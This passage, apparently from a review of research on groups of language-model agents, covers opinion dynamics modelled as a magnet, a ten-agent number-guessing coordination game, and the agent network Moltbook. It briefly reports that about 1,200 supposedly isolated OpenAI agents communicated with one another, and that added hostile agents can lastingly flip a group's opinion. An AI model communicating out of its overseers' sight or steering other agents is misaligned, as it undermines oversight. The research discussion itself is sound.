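This is the mean-field magnet with a field added. The settled states satisfy m = tanh[β(m + h)], where β takes the place of Tc/T. Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent that sees an even split then chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. But if every agent starts with the second opinion, the equation has a stable solution at m = −0.87, so about 94% of them keep supporting the opinion they are biased against. If h is 0.3, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 77% of the time. This solution no longer exists, and the group switches to the first opinion.

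In the experiments, the starting split affected where groups ended up on some questions but not on others. On one question about gender, groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 model always settled on the same side if they started evenly divided. If 90% of the agents started on the other side, nearly all the groups stayed there. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups always ended up supporting renewable energy, whatever the starting split. According to the fitted values of β and h, Gemma groups could get stuck on the side where they started for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, and ChatGPT groups for about 30%.

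A group can also keep its new opinion after the influence that changed it is gone, as a magnet can stay magnetized after the external field is removed. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 discussing the gender question. The group changed sides and did not change back when the 35 left. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had only a temporary effect.

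De Marzo and colleagues warn that small numbers of hostile agents could do this, but 35 out of 85 agents is not a small number. By "misalignment" they mean that a group departs from the opinion it would have reached from an even start, which need not be harmful. The close match with mean-field theory is also less surprising than it would be for a real magnet. A magnet's spins respond to their neighbours, so the theory only approximates its behaviour, but these agents saw the whole group's opinions.

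### Ten agents and a hidden number

In Riedl's guessing game, agents that all do the same thing usually fail. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum must equal a hidden number. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They do not know the size of the group, and they cannot see one another's guesses or exchange messages.

Suppose the hidden number is 173 and all ten agents keep halving the remaining range. They guess 25, then 12, then 18, for sums of 250, 120 and 180. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group ends up alternating between 170 and 180. To succeed, the agents have to make different guesses, for example with seven guessing 17 and three guessing 18.

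Riedl gave groups of GPT-4.1 agents one of three prompts, with 200 groups per prompt. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The second also gave each agent a persona, with details such as a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

Riedl looked for coordination using the tests for synergy and emergence described earlier, with the group's error (the sum of the guesses minus the hidden number) as the large-scale quantity. One control used the time-shifted records mentioned there. The other shuffled the guesses among the agents within each round, which leaves the sum unchanged but removes any lasting roles.

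In only about 3.5% of the groups did the test show, at the 5% significance level, that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents do separately. Chance alone would produce about 5%. The combined result for all the groups was highly significant, so the test provides evidence about the groups as a whole but little about any one of them. A test of synergy between pairs of agents gave clearer results, which were significant in about 32% of groups.

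Lasting differences between agents were more common when the prompt gave them personas, and most common when it also told them to think about the other agents. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only with this third prompt. Even then, the third agent's guesses added almost no information to those of the best pair. Riedl concludes that the agents had aligned themselves with the shared feedback rather than forming more complex combinations.

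Even so, success did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl then examined which groups succeeded, using only the first ten rounds because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the two together did (p = 0.014), and each increased the benefit of the other by 27%. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both alignment on the shared target, which appears as redundancy, and differing roles, which appear as synergy. This is plausible given the example of 173, where agents that ignore the feedback never get close and agents that respond to it identically cannot hit the number. Riedl and Rosas make the second point more generally, arguing that perfectly synchronised copies can provide only redundant information.

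This finding is an association, because Riedl randomly assigned the prompts but not the amounts of synergy and redundancy. The estimated effect of the third prompt on success through increased synergy narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.053). The third prompt also included instructions to consider what roles the other agents might be playing and to complement the group, so the agents' differing roles were partly a response to instructions.

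Riedl repeated the game with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt. These were the success rates:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Agents that had personas and also thought about the others did better than agents with personas alone for only one of the four models, and by just two percentage points. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles about what the others might do, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

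The experiment covers a single task. It does not show that ten agents are better than one, and Riedl never claims that they are. One agent that could name the sum would find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The game is hard only because it divides the answer among agents that cannot communicate with each other. It is therefore useful for detecting coordination, but not for determining when a group is worth using.

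### Agents on a social network

Agents sometimes communicate when nobody has planned for it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents did so in July 2026. Far larger numbers interact openly on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, where they post, comment and vote in thousands of topic-based communities.

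*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports more than 2.8 million registered agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Since there are fewer posts than agents, more than a million agents never wrote a post, so registrations greatly overstate the active population.

Researchers disagree about how social this activity is. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that agents respond strongly to social rewards, adopt the norms of particular communities and enforce those norms on others. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests instead that the activity may be largely a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, with little sustained exchange, or that any social behaviour among agents takes a very different form from human conversation.

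Human influence makes the evidence harder to interpret. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) says Moltbook has no human users in the loop, while *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) says agents and humans coexist there. Agents can have human operators, whose instructions may shape what the agents post. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) therefore asks whether the network's structure comes from decentralised interaction or from central promotion and outside coordination.

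Shared training is a further problem, because agents could behave alike without having influenced one another. Many may run on the same few language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they could also behave much like people on a forum. For example, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Positive feedback could explain this if agents see popular posts more often and so give them more upvotes, as ants reinforce a busy trail. But agents with the same taste could also favour the same posts while voting independently. Hiding vote counts from some agents and showing them posts in random order would help distinguish these explanations.

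The same doubt applies to community norms. Feng and colleagues followed agents over time, which is better than comparing them at a single moment, but nobody assigned the social rewards at random. An agent may write like others in a community because it has read their posts, or because its model writes that way whenever a prompt mentions the topic. One could test this by giving copies of the same model a description of the community, letting only some read the community's posts, and comparing what they write. The naming game avoids much of this problem by using letters that have no meaning in the game. De Marzo and colleagues avoided it by changing the opinions an agent saw while keeping the model and the question the same.
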